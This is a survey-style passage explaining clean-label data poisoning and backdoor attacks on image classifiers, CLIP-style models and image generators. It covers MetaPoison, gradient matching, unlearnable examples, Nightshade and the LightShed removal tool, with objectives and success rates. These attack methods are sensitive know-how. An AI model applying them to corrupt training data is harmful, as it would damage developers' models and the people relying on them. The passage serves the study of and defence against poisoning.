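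These guarantees don't cover feature collision. In that attack, the poisoned dog image and the target fish image have nearly identical features but different correct labels, so no linear classifier on those features can separate them with a reasonable margin. Blum and colleagues exclude cases where no available classifier is perfect, because it is unclear how to define a clean label in those cases.

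Later work lets the learner decline to answer. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023), inputs arrive one at a time, and some are planted by an attacker but correctly labelled. The learner is not penalised for declining on planted inputs. If it knows the distribution of clean inputs, its error depends on the VC dimension $d$, as it does without an attacker. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) removes the need to know the distribution, provided the attacker doesn't react to the learner's choices. Over $T$ rounds, the number of wrong answers and refusals on clean inputs then grows roughly as $d^2T^{3/4}$, so their share of all rounds shrinks towards zero. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) studies how far a learner can reduce either kind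 of error by allowing more of the other.

### Images without one obvious label

The theory assumes that each image has one correct label, but a real image may not. Shafahi and colleagues judged that if an aeroplane were laid over a small picture of a frog at 30% opacity, a labeller would almost certainly still call it "frog". At 50% the aeroplane is noticeable. A person may notice the faint outline of a wing and still answer "frog". Such an image meets the clean-label condition even though it looks manipulated, so it may work for an attacker who relies on labellers but not for one who has to get past a suspicious reviewer.

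If people disagree about an image, $h(x)$ is not well defined. Suppose six in ten labellers would label each poisoned image "frog". An attacker who can't set labels has to submit about 83 images to get 50 with that label. An attacker who sets the labels can submit 50, since a reviewer has little reason to remove a label that most people would accept.

The definition of a correct label is harder to apply to pictures with several objects. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that someone who wants a face recognition system to mistake Bob for Alice could add Bob to group photographs that include Alice. The label "Alice" is true but incomplete, and whether it counts as correct depends on the labellers' instructions for pictures of more than one person.

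Some published poison fails the condition or comes close to failing it. When Zhu and colleagues used feature collision against many networks at once, one picture labelled "hook" visibly contained almost a whole fish. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, larger pixel changes made the backdoor stronger but the labels less believable. Medium bounds on the changes gave more than 70% success with 75 images but occasionally produced a picture that looked mislabelled, and the largest bound visibly distorted the images. They therefore chose a smaller bound that kept the labels plausible for their tests on all ten classes.

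## Poison made by small changes to real images

The pixel changes in clean-label attacks have to be small enough that the original label still looks right. Researchers usually enforce this with a perturbation bound. If no value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the feasible set is

$$F_\varepsilon=\{(\tilde x,y)\;:\;(x,y)\text{ is a real sample},\ \lVert\tilde x-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon,\ \tilde x\text{ is a valid image}\}.$$

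### What eight brightness levels allow

An image file stores each colour value of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers often rescale to run from 0 to 1. The most common bound, $\varepsilon=8/255\approx0.031$, therefore lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to eight levels, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values, and the attacker may change all of them at once.

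Some methods instead cap the overall distance, which is the square root of the summed squared changes. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) compares two methods that set this cap at 1, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Under this cap, an attacker could shift all 3,072 values in an image by about 4.6 levels each, or change only one value, from 0 to 255.

The bound is a substitute for checking that a person wouldn't notice the change. A person can't check the image after each of thousands of small adjustments, but a program can clip every value back into the permitted range. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, call changes of up to 8/255 imperceptible, based on earlier research on adversarial examples. Liu and colleagues cite them for the same limit.

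A bound on how much each pixel value may change can allow visible changes and rule out natural-looking ones. Suppose every value in a patch of clear sky is 200, and an attacker changes alternate stripes to 192 and 208. Each value changes by only 8 levels, but neighbouring stripes now differ by 16, which a viewer may well see. The same stripes would disappear in a picture of grass. Brightening a whole photograph by 20 levels breaks the bound but looks natural. Shifting the picture sideways by one pixel does too, because it can change the values along a sharp edge by 100 levels or more.

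*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) lets the attacker move each pixel value by up to eight levels and also recolour the image slightly, replacing each colour with a similar one wherever it occurs. An area of a single colour stays a single colour, so the recolouring adds no visible grain.

### MetaPoison: looking two training steps ahead

Feature collision relies on a network whose early layers hardly change, so it fails when the victim trains a new network from random parameters. To attack such a victim directly, the attacker has to solve the usual two-level problem. Solving it exactly requires tracing the effect of each poisoned pixel through the whole training run, which is about 100,000 steps long on CIFAR-10.

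MetaPoison traces it through only two. Let $L(\theta)$ be the training loss on the clean data and the poison together, and let $L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)$ be the attacker's loss, which is low when the network assigns the target image to the wrong class the attacker has chosen. Starting from the parameters $\theta_0$ of a surrogate model, the attacker calculates

$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\alpha\nabla L(\theta_0),\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\alpha\nabla L(\theta_1),$$

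where $\alpha$ is the size of a training step. Both steps use the poisoned images, so $\theta_2$ depends on their pixels, and the chain rule gives the slope of $L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)$ with respect to each pixel. The attacker moves the pixels a little way down this slope, clips them to the bound and repeats the process 60 times.

Poison that works after two training steps on one surrogate may do nothing to another network, or to the same network later in training. The attack therefore averages the gradient over 24 surrogates at different stages of training, and restarts each from new random parameters when its training ends. Poison made with a single surrogate was ineffective. Without the restarts, the success rate fell from 60% to 51%. Looking two steps ahead worked better than looking one step ahead, but looking up to nine ahead helped little more.

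In one test, with frog images as the poison and an aeroplane image as the target, two training steps were not enough on average to change the target's class. Optimizing the poison lowered the attacker's loss, averaged over the surrogates, from about 9 to about 4, but misclassification requires a loss below zero. The poison changes the network only slightly each time it appears in training, but these changes add up.

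When victims trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, or 500 images, MetaPoison succeeded 40–90% of the time, depending on the network and the two classes involved. The success rate dropped sharply as the share of poison fell from 1% to 0.1%. When victims instead started from an already trained network known to the attacker, about 25 images (0.05%) were enough for a 100% success rate, even without recolouring.

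### Gradient matching

If an attacker could add the target image to the training set with the wrong label, training would directly lower the attacker's loss. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) look for slightly altered, correctly labelled images that push the network's parameters in the same direction as the mislabelled target would.

Let $x_t$ be the target, $y_p$ the wrong class, and $x_i+\delta_i$ the poisoned images, which all come from class $y_p$. The two gradients to compare are

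$$g_t=\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta;x_t,y_p),\qquad g_P=\sum_i\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta;x_i+\delta_i,y_p).$$

The attacker takes a network trained on clean data, keeps its parameters fixed, and chooses the changes $\delta_i$ within the perturbation bound to minimize

$$1-\frac{\langle g_t,g_P\rangle}{\lVert g_t\rVert\,\lVert g_P\rVert}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

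To see why this alignment steers training, let $G$ be the gradient of the whole training loss, clean data included. One training step changes the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta-\alpha G$, and for a small step the attacker's loss changes by approximately

$$-\alpha\,\langle g_t,G\rangle.$$

If the angle between $g_t$ and $G$ is less than 90°, the attacker's loss falls, even though the victim is only trying to lower the training loss. Geiping and colleagues proved that if the steps are small enough and the angle eventually stays clearly below 90°, training moves towards parameters where the attacker's loss is flat. These are usually the parameters the attacker wants, but the loss can level off before the target changes class.

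The attack may fail because the angle has to stay below 90° throughout training, but the attacker optimizes the poison for only one set of parameters. Geiping and colleagues therefore measured the cosine of the angle during training, which is positive when the angle is below 90°. On clean data it started positive and then turned negative, so ordinary training made the target harder to misclassify. With the poison it stayed positive until the end of training.

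Without the perturbation bound, the attacker could make a poisoned image an exact copy of the target, mislabelled as $y_p$, and the two gradients in the objective would match at every stage of training. Because of the bound, the attacker has to imitate that effect with many images that still look like members of class $y_p$.

Victims usually flip and crop training images at random, which can spoil the attacker's pixel changes. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5%. When the attacker applied random flips and crops while designing the poison, the rate recovered to 91%. Matching the length of the gradients as well as their direction lowered the rate to 61%, although Chen and colleagues later found that matching length helped against photographs of physical objects.

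### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 2020

All victims in the table trained their models from scratch. The gradient-matching attacker knew the type of network but not its starting parameters or the order of the training images.

| Attack | Dataset and network | Largest change per value | Share of training set | Share of poisoned class | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaPoison | CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 8 levels, plus recolouring | 1% | 10% | 72% |
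| Gradient matching | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 16 levels | 1% | 10% | 90% |
| Gradient matching | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8 levels | 1% | 10% | 45% |
| Gradient matching | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 8 levels | 0.05% | about 50% | 80% |

Gradient matching appears to work much better on CIFAR-10 under a looser bound, but the two success rates come from different sets of targets, one of ten and the other of 100. In a direct comparison under a bound of 16 levels, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time, MetaPoison 42.5% and feature collision about 1%.

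The ImageNet result was new because earlier methods needed too much computing time. Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison would have taken more than 500 days on one graphics processor to poison ImageNet, whereas gradient matching took less than four hours. The success rate is based on only ten targets with one training run each, and the attack succeeded on eight of them.

The share of 0.05% also makes the attack look easier than it is. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, so 0.05% is around 640 images, and all of them come from one class of about 1,280. The attacker has to alter half the pictures of Labrador retrievers, for example. An attacker who poisons only one class can't go much beyond 0.1% of the dataset, because the class has no more images. When Huang, Geiping and colleagues spread the poison over all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the attack reached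 the chosen wrong class 40–50% of the time with 10% of the whole dataset poisoned.

The attacker doesn't need every poisoned image to reach the victim. When Geiping and colleagues randomly discarded half of the ImageNet training data, clean and poisoned alike, the attack succeeded in all five runs. With 70% discarded, it succeeded in three of five. The proportion of poisoned images stayed the same, so these tests don't show what happens when a victim collects the clean images but misses most of the poisoned ones.

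### Unlearnable examples

A different line of work perturbs a whole dataset to make it useless for training. Here the person who changes the images is usually their owner, who wants to publish them without letting others train on them. Huang, Ma and colleagues call such images unlearnable examples. They make them by solving

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\min_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta;x_i+\delta_i,y_i).$$

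The procedure alternates between updating the network and updating the changes $\delta_i$, in both cases to lower the training loss. An image that the network already classifies with almost no loss produces almost no gradient, so a network later trained on it learns little from its real content. Changes of up to eight levels to every CIFAR-10 training image reduced accuracy on clean test images from 95% to 20%, where guessing would give 10%.

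Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, raised the loss instead of lowering it. They changed each image until a network trained on clean data misclassified it, but kept the correct label. With the same bound, training on these images reduced accuracy to 6%, which is worse than random guessing. On ImageNet, they pushed all the images of each class towards one wrong class. This reduced accuracy from 67% to 1.5% with a bound of eight levels, and to 3.6% with a bound of four.

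Fowl and colleagues attribute the poison's effect to features of the wrong class in the changes. If every dog picture carries faint cat features and the label "dog", the network learns to associate cat features with "dog", and then classifies real cats as dogs. When Fowl and colleagues relabeled the altered images to match those faint features, accuracy rose from 6% to 76%. Huang, Ma and colleagues had found that raising the loss image by image didn't stop a network from learning. The results probably differ because their search was weaker, with 20 steps per image compared with 250 for Fowl and colleagues.

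Many of these perturbations work as shortcuts, because the network can learn to predict the label more easily from the added pattern than from the picture. Liu and colleagues used only a linear classifier to design perturbations for all of CIFAR-10 in about 40 seconds. These perturbations cut a ResNet-18's accuracy to 13%. When they added perturbations from the training set to randomly chosen clean test images, the trained network predicted the perturbation's class 96% of the time, whatever the picture showed.

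### When part of the dataset stays clean

The effect almost disappears once the victim has a modest number of clean images. The table gives CIFAR-10 test accuracy from the experiments by Huang, Ma and colleagues.

| Share of images perturbed | Accuracy, trained on all images (%) | Accuracy, trained on the clean images only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.4 | 93.8 |
| 40% | 93.1 | 92.6 |
| 60% | 91.9 | 89.8 |
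| 80% | 86.9 | 84.3 |
| 100% | 19.9 | – |

Even with 80% of the images perturbed, the remaining 10,000 were enough for 84% accuracy. The 40,000 perturbed images added only a little to that, as the owner wanted, but they didn't spoil what the network learned from the others. Fowl and colleagues found much the same with their stronger attack. With half of CIFAR-10 perturbed, accuracy was 92.2%, compared with 92.5% for the clean half alone.

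Liu and colleagues offer an explanation in terms of gradients. Let $u$ be the perturbed share, and let $L_c$ and $L_u$ be the average losses on the clean and perturbed images. A small training step changes the clean loss by approximately

$$-\alpha\,\big\langle\nabla L_c,\;(1-u)\nabla L_c+u\nabla L_u\big\rangle.$$

The two gradients were nearly perpendicular when measured during training. The term with $\nabla L_u$ therefore nearly vanishes, leaving approximately $-\alpha(1-u)\lVert\nabla L_c\rVert^2$. With 80% of the images perturbed, each step still reduces the clean loss, but only by a fifth as much as it would with no perturbed images. Gradient matching succeeds because the attacker deliberately creates the gradient alignment that is missing here.

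The gradients need not be perpendicular, and some perturbations do harm a partly clean dataset. In *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022), a network trained on only the clean 5% of the data reached about 75% accuracy, and adding the other 95%, which was perturbed, lowered this by about 9%. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports a much larger drop, from 91.2% accuracy with only the clean half of the images to 69.7% when the perturbed half was included. Accuracy also dropped noticeably at other proportions.

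That result is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' conclusion that unlearnable examples can't substantially reduce accuracy when part of the dataset is clean. Two other papers report results closer to that conclusion. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) found slight drops in accuracy when 10–30% of the images were perturbed and small gains at other proportions. In *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026), accuracy at most proportions stayed close to that of a model trained on the clean images alone.

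### Plausibility instead of pixel distance

Text has no equivalent of a brightness level, so protecting it requires a different limit on changes. *TextCloak* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to rewrite instructions so that other models learn little from fine-tuning on them. Training rewards the rewriting model when a surrogate fine-tuned on its output makes more errors on clean data. It penalizes the model when the text drifts too far from the original meaning or becomes much less fluent, as measured by other language models. The method impaired fine-tuning across nine language models.

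An attacker can similarly use a generative model to produce poison images. In a generative adversarial network, a generator turns random numbers into images while a second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real ones. To make poison, the attacker also rewards the generator for damaging the victim's model. The discriminator's output can replace the outlier score in the trade-off that Frederickson and colleagues proposed.

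A generated poisoned image needs no original. A generated dog may differ from every real photograph by far more than eight levels and still look like an ordinary dog, so its pose, background or lighting can change in ways that a perturbation bound rules out. But the discriminator is only another proxy for human judgment, and a generated picture can look like a real photograph without clearly belonging to the class on its label.

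Giving an attacker more freedom to change images doesn't necessarily produce better poison. In the backdoor experiments by Turner and colleagues, images blended with a generator worked less well than images with small pixel changes. Muñoz-González and colleagues proposed poisoning with generative adversarial networks in 2019, and Geiping and colleagues list this among attacks shown only in limited settings. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, also train a network to generate poison, but mainly for speed, since it can produce tens of thousands of coordinated samples in one pass.

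### What a small share has achieved

Slightly changing a small share of the training images can make a network misclassify one chosen image, though the success rate depends heavily on the target. The poison has almost no effect on how the network classifies other images. Gradient matching with 1% of the training set poisoned changed overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 0.1 percentage points.

Attacking several targets at once is harder. With the same 1% of poison and a bound of 16 levels, the success rate per target fell from 90% for one target to 65% for two and 36% for four. With 4% poison and 16 targets, it was 18%, or about three of the 16. The targets were unrelated images, so poison made for one did little to cause the others to be misclassified.

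An attacker who controls all the images of a class can also keep a network from reliably recognizing that class. Huang, Ma and colleagues perturbed the photographs of 50 people in a face dataset of 10,575 people. The trained network recognized those 50 people only 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everybody else, and Fowl and colleagues later reduced the 16% to 8%. The 50 people were only about 0.5% of those in the dataset, but the network had no clean photographs of them to learn from. It could still often tell whether two photographs of these people showed the same person, because it had learned to compare faces from everyone else's photographs.

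No attack described here has made a network broadly inaccurate with a small share of slightly changed images. When Huang, Geiping and colleagues adapted MetaPoison to raise the error on all test images, the error rose by only a few percentage points. The perturbation bound is only part of the reason, because the attack by Lu and colleagues had no such bound and still did only moderate damage to a ResNet-18 with 3% poison.

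The gradients show why the two goals differ so much. Clean training images have little effect on how the network classifies one particular target, so a small influence from the poison can decide its class. An attacker who wants errors on everything needs poison whose gradient points almost exactly opposite to that of the clean data. If 1% of the images are poisoned, their average gradient must be 99 times as strong as the average gradient of the clean images to cancel it. Unlearnable examples avoid this problem because they leave hardly any clean images in the dataset.

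## Transfer to models the attacker has not seen

Attackers who rely on a surrogate model need their poison to transfer to the victim's. Researchers use the word "transfer" for three different changes between the attacker's own tests and the real attack:

- The architecture changes. The attacker designs poison on one type of network, and the victim trains another.
- The training method changes. The attacker expects the victim to freeze an existing network and train only its last layer, but the victim trains a whole network from random parameters.
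- The scale changes. The attack works on a small model and dataset, and the victim's are far larger.

### A different architecture

Poison made with MetaPoison using a ResNet-20 as the surrogate network succeeded more than 70% of the time on two other types of network. Poison made using one of those, VGG13, worked much less well on ResNet-20. Huang, Geiping and colleagues suggest that VGG13 was a poor surrogate because it lacks batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network and may keep the poison from fitting one surrogate too closely.

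Gradient matching, which makes poison push the parameters in the same direction as a mislabelled target, transfers better to some architectures than to others. Geiping and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 as the surrogate and limiting changes to eight brightness levels. The attack succeeded 45% of the time against newly trained ResNet-18s, 36% against MobileNet-V2 and 8% against VGG11. With six surrogates, two of each type, the rates were 49%, 38% and 35% respectively. One set of poisoned images can therefore work against several architectures, but the second experiment doesn't test transfer to unseen architectures because the surrogates included all three.

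### From a frozen network to training from scratch

Feature collision and Bullseye Polytope rely on a network whose features barely change. Geiping and colleagues tested both objectives on victims trained from scratch. Against a ResNet-18, where feature collision had almost never worked, Bullseye Polytope succeeded only 4% of the time with a bound of 16 levels. Against a small six-layer network, with a bound of 32 levels, feature collision succeeded 53% of the time, Bullseye Polytope 79% and gradient matching 86%. The older attacks can therefore work against training from scratch if the network is shallow and the changes are large, but such a success is weak evidence that they would work on deeper networks.

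### The unified benchmark

These comparisons are hard across papers because each paper uses its own networks, training settings and limits. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reproduced four attacks under conditions close to the original ones, then changed one condition at a time. The attacks were feature collision, Convex Polytope, the clean-label backdoor by Turner and colleagues, and the hidden-trigger backdoor, which gives poisoned images the features of a picture with the trigger but leaves the trigger out of the training set.

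The table gives success rates in percent, from 100 trials each.

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original paper | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Random flips and crops, common optimizer | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| Victim uses a ResNet-18 | 4 | 88 | 80 | 18 |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 levels | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
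| Pretraining and fine-tuning on different datasets | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
| Victim's architecture differs from the surrogate's | 4 | 16 | 86 | 2 |

Two of the figures didn't change because the original tests already included the condition. Convex Polytope was tested on a ResNet-18 victim, and the clean-label backdoor on a victim with a different architecture. Nearly every other change towards ordinary practice hurt the attacks, often severely. The exception is that Convex Polytope did better when the pretraining and fine-tuning data no longer overlapped. Mirroring the target photograph reduced the success rate of feature collision to 7% and that of Convex Polytope to 40%.

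The benchmark fixes these conditions for all attacks. A program randomly picks the targets and the images to poison, and every attack uses the same ones. No pixel value may change by more than eight levels, and victims train with random flips and crops. The attacker receives one trained network.

In the CIFAR-10 transfer test, the victim freezes a network trained on CIFAR-100 and trains a new last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. In the from-scratch test, the victim trains on all 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned. A second set of tests uses TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, with 250 poisoned images. The results, again in percent, include figures for Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching.

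| Attack | CIFAR-10, known network | CIFAR-10, unseen architecture | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, known network | TinyImageNet, unseen architecture | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
| Convex Polytope | 33 | 7 | 1 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 9 | 2 | 100 | 11 | 44 |
| Gradient matching | – | – | 26 | – | – | 32 |
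| Clean-label backdoor | 5 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Bullseye Polytope is by far the best attack on a frozen network the attacker knows, but it loses about nine tenths of its success when the architecture is unfamiliar. It also succeeded 44% of the time against models trained from scratch on TinyImageNet, which is surprising because it wasn't designed for that setting. However, that test had only 25 trials, and the victim used the same type of network as the attacker.

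More surrogates and more poison can help against unfamiliar networks. When the attacker poisoned a tenth of the training set (250 of 2,500 images), feature collision succeeded 17% of the time in the unseen-architecture test with one surrogate and 69% with several. But Schwarzschild and colleagues consider even the standard 25 images a lot, since they are 10% of the class they come from. In the first 100 Google Images results for each CIFAR-10 class, they found that the website with the most pictures supplied only 5 to 14 of them.

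#### The same share of a larger dataset

Schwarzschild and colleagues also increased the training set from 500 images to 50,000 while keeping the poison share at 1%, which raised the number of poisons from 5 to 500. Under conditions close to those in the original papers, Convex Polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 26%. The clean-label backdoor's rose from 6% to 92%, with almost all of the increase coming after the number of poisons passed 200, and feature collision's rose from 46% to 78%. The poison share alone therefore doesn't describe how strong an attacker is, since at the same 1% Convex Polytope far outperformed the backdoor with 500 images but did worse than it with 50,000.

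#### Clean labels that weren't

Some of the poison in the original settings was visibly distorted. Feature collision penalized large changes but set no fixed limit, and it made one picture of a cat unrecognizable. A careful human couldn't label that image "cat", so it isn't clean-label poison. Convex Polytope allowed changes of up to 25.5 levels and produced an extremely noisy image of an aeroplane. A labeller might still call it an aeroplane, but would be unlikely to mistake it for an ordinary photograph. The benchmark's limit of eight levels is meant to exclude both kinds of distortion.

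### Why average success rates mislead

Even under fixed conditions, an average success rate is a poor guide to the result for a particular target. Xu and colleagues ran 900 gradient-matching attacks on aeroplane photographs. The attacks succeeded 78.94% of the time on average, but 58.67% of them worked in every trial and 17.44% worked in less than 40% of trials. The attacker knew the training data, the architecture and the training procedure, so the failures were not caused by an unfamiliar victim model.

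Xu and colleagues propose ways to predict the difficulty without running an attack. The simplest is to train clean models repeatedly and count how often they classify the target correctly along the way. With $M$ training runs of $N$ epochs (passes through the data), *ergodic prediction accuracy* is

$$\mathrm{EPA}=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{f_{m,n}(x_t)=y_t\},$$

where $f_{m,n}$ is the model from run $m$ after epoch $n$, and $y_t$ is the target's true class. A target that models classify correctly from early on should be hard to poison. If the true class is unknown, the *dominant prediction score* counts the most frequent prediction instead.

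On CIFAR-10, with 100 clean training runs, the attack caused the intended misclassification 47% of the time for the 50 aeroplanes with the highest EPA and 94% of the time for the 50 with the lowest. For one car with an EPA of 0.999, the attack succeeded in 22% of trials. Targets with nearly identical confidence in the final model differed widely in how easy they were to poison, so confidence could not replace EPA as a measure of difficulty.

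The contrast between the extremes exaggerates how well EPA predicts difficulty, though. Even clean models usually misclassify some low-EPA images. In 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of target and wrong class, the clean model already predicted the class the attacker wanted, and Xu and colleagues excluded these from their finer analysis. Among 200 randomly chosen aeroplanes, the correlation between EPA and attack success was only −0.14 for gradient matching, but −0.51 for Bullseye Polytope. On TinyImageNet, EPA didn't predict difficulty reliably, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the models having too few images per class to learn well.

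Two other measures depend on the wrong class $y_p$ that the attacker wants. The *poisoning distance* is the smallest single training step, taken directly on the mislabelled target, that changes a clean model's answer:

$$\delta=\min\{\eta>0: f(x_t;\theta_c-\eta g)=y_p\},\qquad g=\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta_c;x_t,y_p).$$

Here $\theta_c$ are the clean model's parameters. The step also gives parameters that misclassify the target, and the threshold $\tau$ from Lu and colleagues gives the least poison that could make training end at those parameters. Computing $\delta$ for all nine wrong classes takes about a second once a clean model exists. Both measures usually, but not always, identified the easier wrong class. For horses, for example, both were larger for the class that was easiest to reach.

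An attacker who needs one specific image misclassified can't rely on the 79% average success rate, and more poison may not help much. For the ten hardest targets in one test, raising the share of poison from 1% to 5% increased success only from 64% to 73%. But an attacker who can choose among many targets can pick an easy one, so the average understates the danger to the defender. Xu and colleagues recommend judging attacks by the hardest targets and protecting the easiest targets first.

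### A commercial service

The MetaPoison and gradient-matching papers, which share five authors, both tested their poison on Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains an image classifier on uploaded data without revealing the architecture or training settings. For MetaPoison, Huang, Geiping and colleagues uploaded CIFAR-10 with poison designed on a ResNet-20 and had the service train 20 models, two for each of ten target birds. When 0.5% of the images (250) were poisoned, more than 15% of the attacks succeeded.

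Geiping and colleagues uploaded ImageNet with 0.1% poison and a looser bound of 32 levels. They tested one target in five training runs. The attacker's class was among the model's top five answers every time, but it ranked first only once. These tests show that poison can affect a model the attacker knows nothing about, but it succeeds much less often than on familiar networks. In both cases, the researchers supplied the whole training set.

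### Models trained on images and captions

CLIP-style models learn from pictures and captions collected from the web. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, another does the same for a caption, and training makes the lists for matching pairs similar. To classify a picture, the user compares its list with the lists for captions such as "a photo of a dog". Nobody checks the millions of captions by hand, so an attacker can write false ones.

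Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, paired a target image with several captions describing the wrong class. Using several captions matters because the model could otherwise learn an odd meaning for one caption without changing how it represents the image. With three poisoned pairs among 3 million, the model assigned the image to the chosen wrong class, one of 1,000, in 40% of trials. With 15 among 15 million, the same 0.0001% share, it did so in 20%. The two datasets differ in more than size, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

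Backdoor attacks needed more poisoned images. When 300 of the 3 million training images (0.01%) carried a small patch, about half the attacks succeeded. Carlini and Terzis then kept the number of poisoned images fixed, varied the size of the training set, and measured how similar the model's representations of two unrelated images were when both carried the patch. With 300 poisoned images, the effect was about equally strong for 50,000 training images and for 3 million. With 75, it stayed steady up to a million training images and then weakened. Researchers later found a comparable pattern in language models.

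Larger models were easier to backdoor. Networks with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, those with 5 million sometimes did, and those with 30 million consistently did. Even the largest networks were small by current standards, so extending the trend to much bigger models is a guess.

These attacks use real photographs with false captions, so they meet a validity requirement but are not clean-label. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) assumes the same kind of attacker and describes how to find the poisoned images in the training data.

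### Nightshade and image generators

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion learn from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, so poisoning even 1% of the data would take millions of images. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nightshade* that an attacker who wants to corrupt a single concept competes with far fewer images, because few captions mention any one concept. In a widely used collection of 600 million image-caption pairs, more than 92% of the nouns each appear in under 0.04% of the captions, and even "dog" appears in only about 0.1%.

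To make a generator draw cats when asked for dogs, the attacker takes a real, correctly captioned photograph $x$ of a dog and an image $x^a$ that a generator produced for "a photo of a cat". The attacker then looks for a small change $\Delta$ to the dog picture that minimizes

$$\lVert F(x+\Delta)-F(x^a)\rVert^2+\alpha\max\{d(x+\Delta,x)-p,\,0\}.$$

$F$ is the generator's image encoder, which turns a picture into features, and $d$ uses another neural network to measure how different two pictures look. The penalty, with weight $\alpha$, applies when this difference exceeds the limit $p$. The method is feature collision with a perceptual limit instead of a pixel bound. Generated cats are good images to imitate because they are typical and consistent, so the poisoned images all push training in the same direction.

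Shan and colleagues trained one image generator from scratch on 1 million image-caption pairs and further trained three existing ones, including Stable Diffusion XL, on 100,000 new pairs. Fifty poisoned images per concept made 70–80% of the pictures generated for that concept show something else, and 200 raised the share to more than 84%. Adding 500–1,000 ordinary cat pictures captioned as dogs had a similar effect, but a program that compares images with captions detected most of them.

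Poison transferred between generators much better than it did between models in the classifier benchmark. With 200 poisoned images designed on a different generator from the victim's, the success rate was 72–90%. Poison designed on Stable Diffusion XL transferred best, at 85–90%. The poison also affected related words, so a generator poisoned on "dog" made mistakes on "puppy".

The small number of poison images needed depends on the training set-up. If "dog" appears in 0.1% of captions, 100,000 new image-caption pairs contain only about 100 clean dog pictures, no more than the attacker adds. For the generator trained from scratch, the number of poison images required grew in proportion to the clean data, at about 2% of the clean images related to the concept. The pretrained generators had seen an average of 986,000 such images per concept. If the same proportion held at that scale, poisoning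 a generator trained from scratch on that much data would take roughly 20,000 images per concept.

Broad damage also required poisoning a large share of the new training data. When Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts with 100 images each, Stable Diffusion XL scored worse than a generator from 2017, even on prompts the attack did not target. The 25,000 poisoned images made up a fifth of the mixture, alongside 100,000 clean ones.

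#### The dispute over removal

Shan and colleagues released Nightshade as a free program for artists who don't want developers to train on their work, and people downloaded it 250,000 times in five days. In their own tests, the poison withstood several defences. Discarding the images with the highest training loss removed 47% of the 300 poison images, but the remaining 159 were still enough for the attack to work. Replacing all captions with machine-written ones lowered success by less than 6%, because the captioning program still described the poisoned dog images as dogs.

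Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues later built *LightShed* (2025), a tool that detects Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy, according to the University of Cambridge, and then removes the pattern Nightshade added. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that LightShed trains a network to ignore what a picture shows and reconstruct only the added pattern. If the reconstruction contains enough information, LightShed flags the picture and subtracts the pattern. This works because the pattern is more regular than the image it is hidden in.

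Shan and colleagues had already argued that if developers discard every image they detect, Nightshade acts as a "do-not-train" filter, which is what the artists wanted. That is a good answer to detection for artists, though not for an attacker who wants to damage the generator. It doesn't apply when developers can remove the poison from the images, since they then have no reason to discard them.

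LightShed was trained on publicly available poisoned images, so a modified version of Nightshade might evade it for a while. But a developer may not need a specialized tool like LightShed. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) tested six protection schemes and found that ordinary image-editing models, given a simple text prompt, removed the protective changes better than existing specialized methods.

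## Defences tested against constrained poisoning

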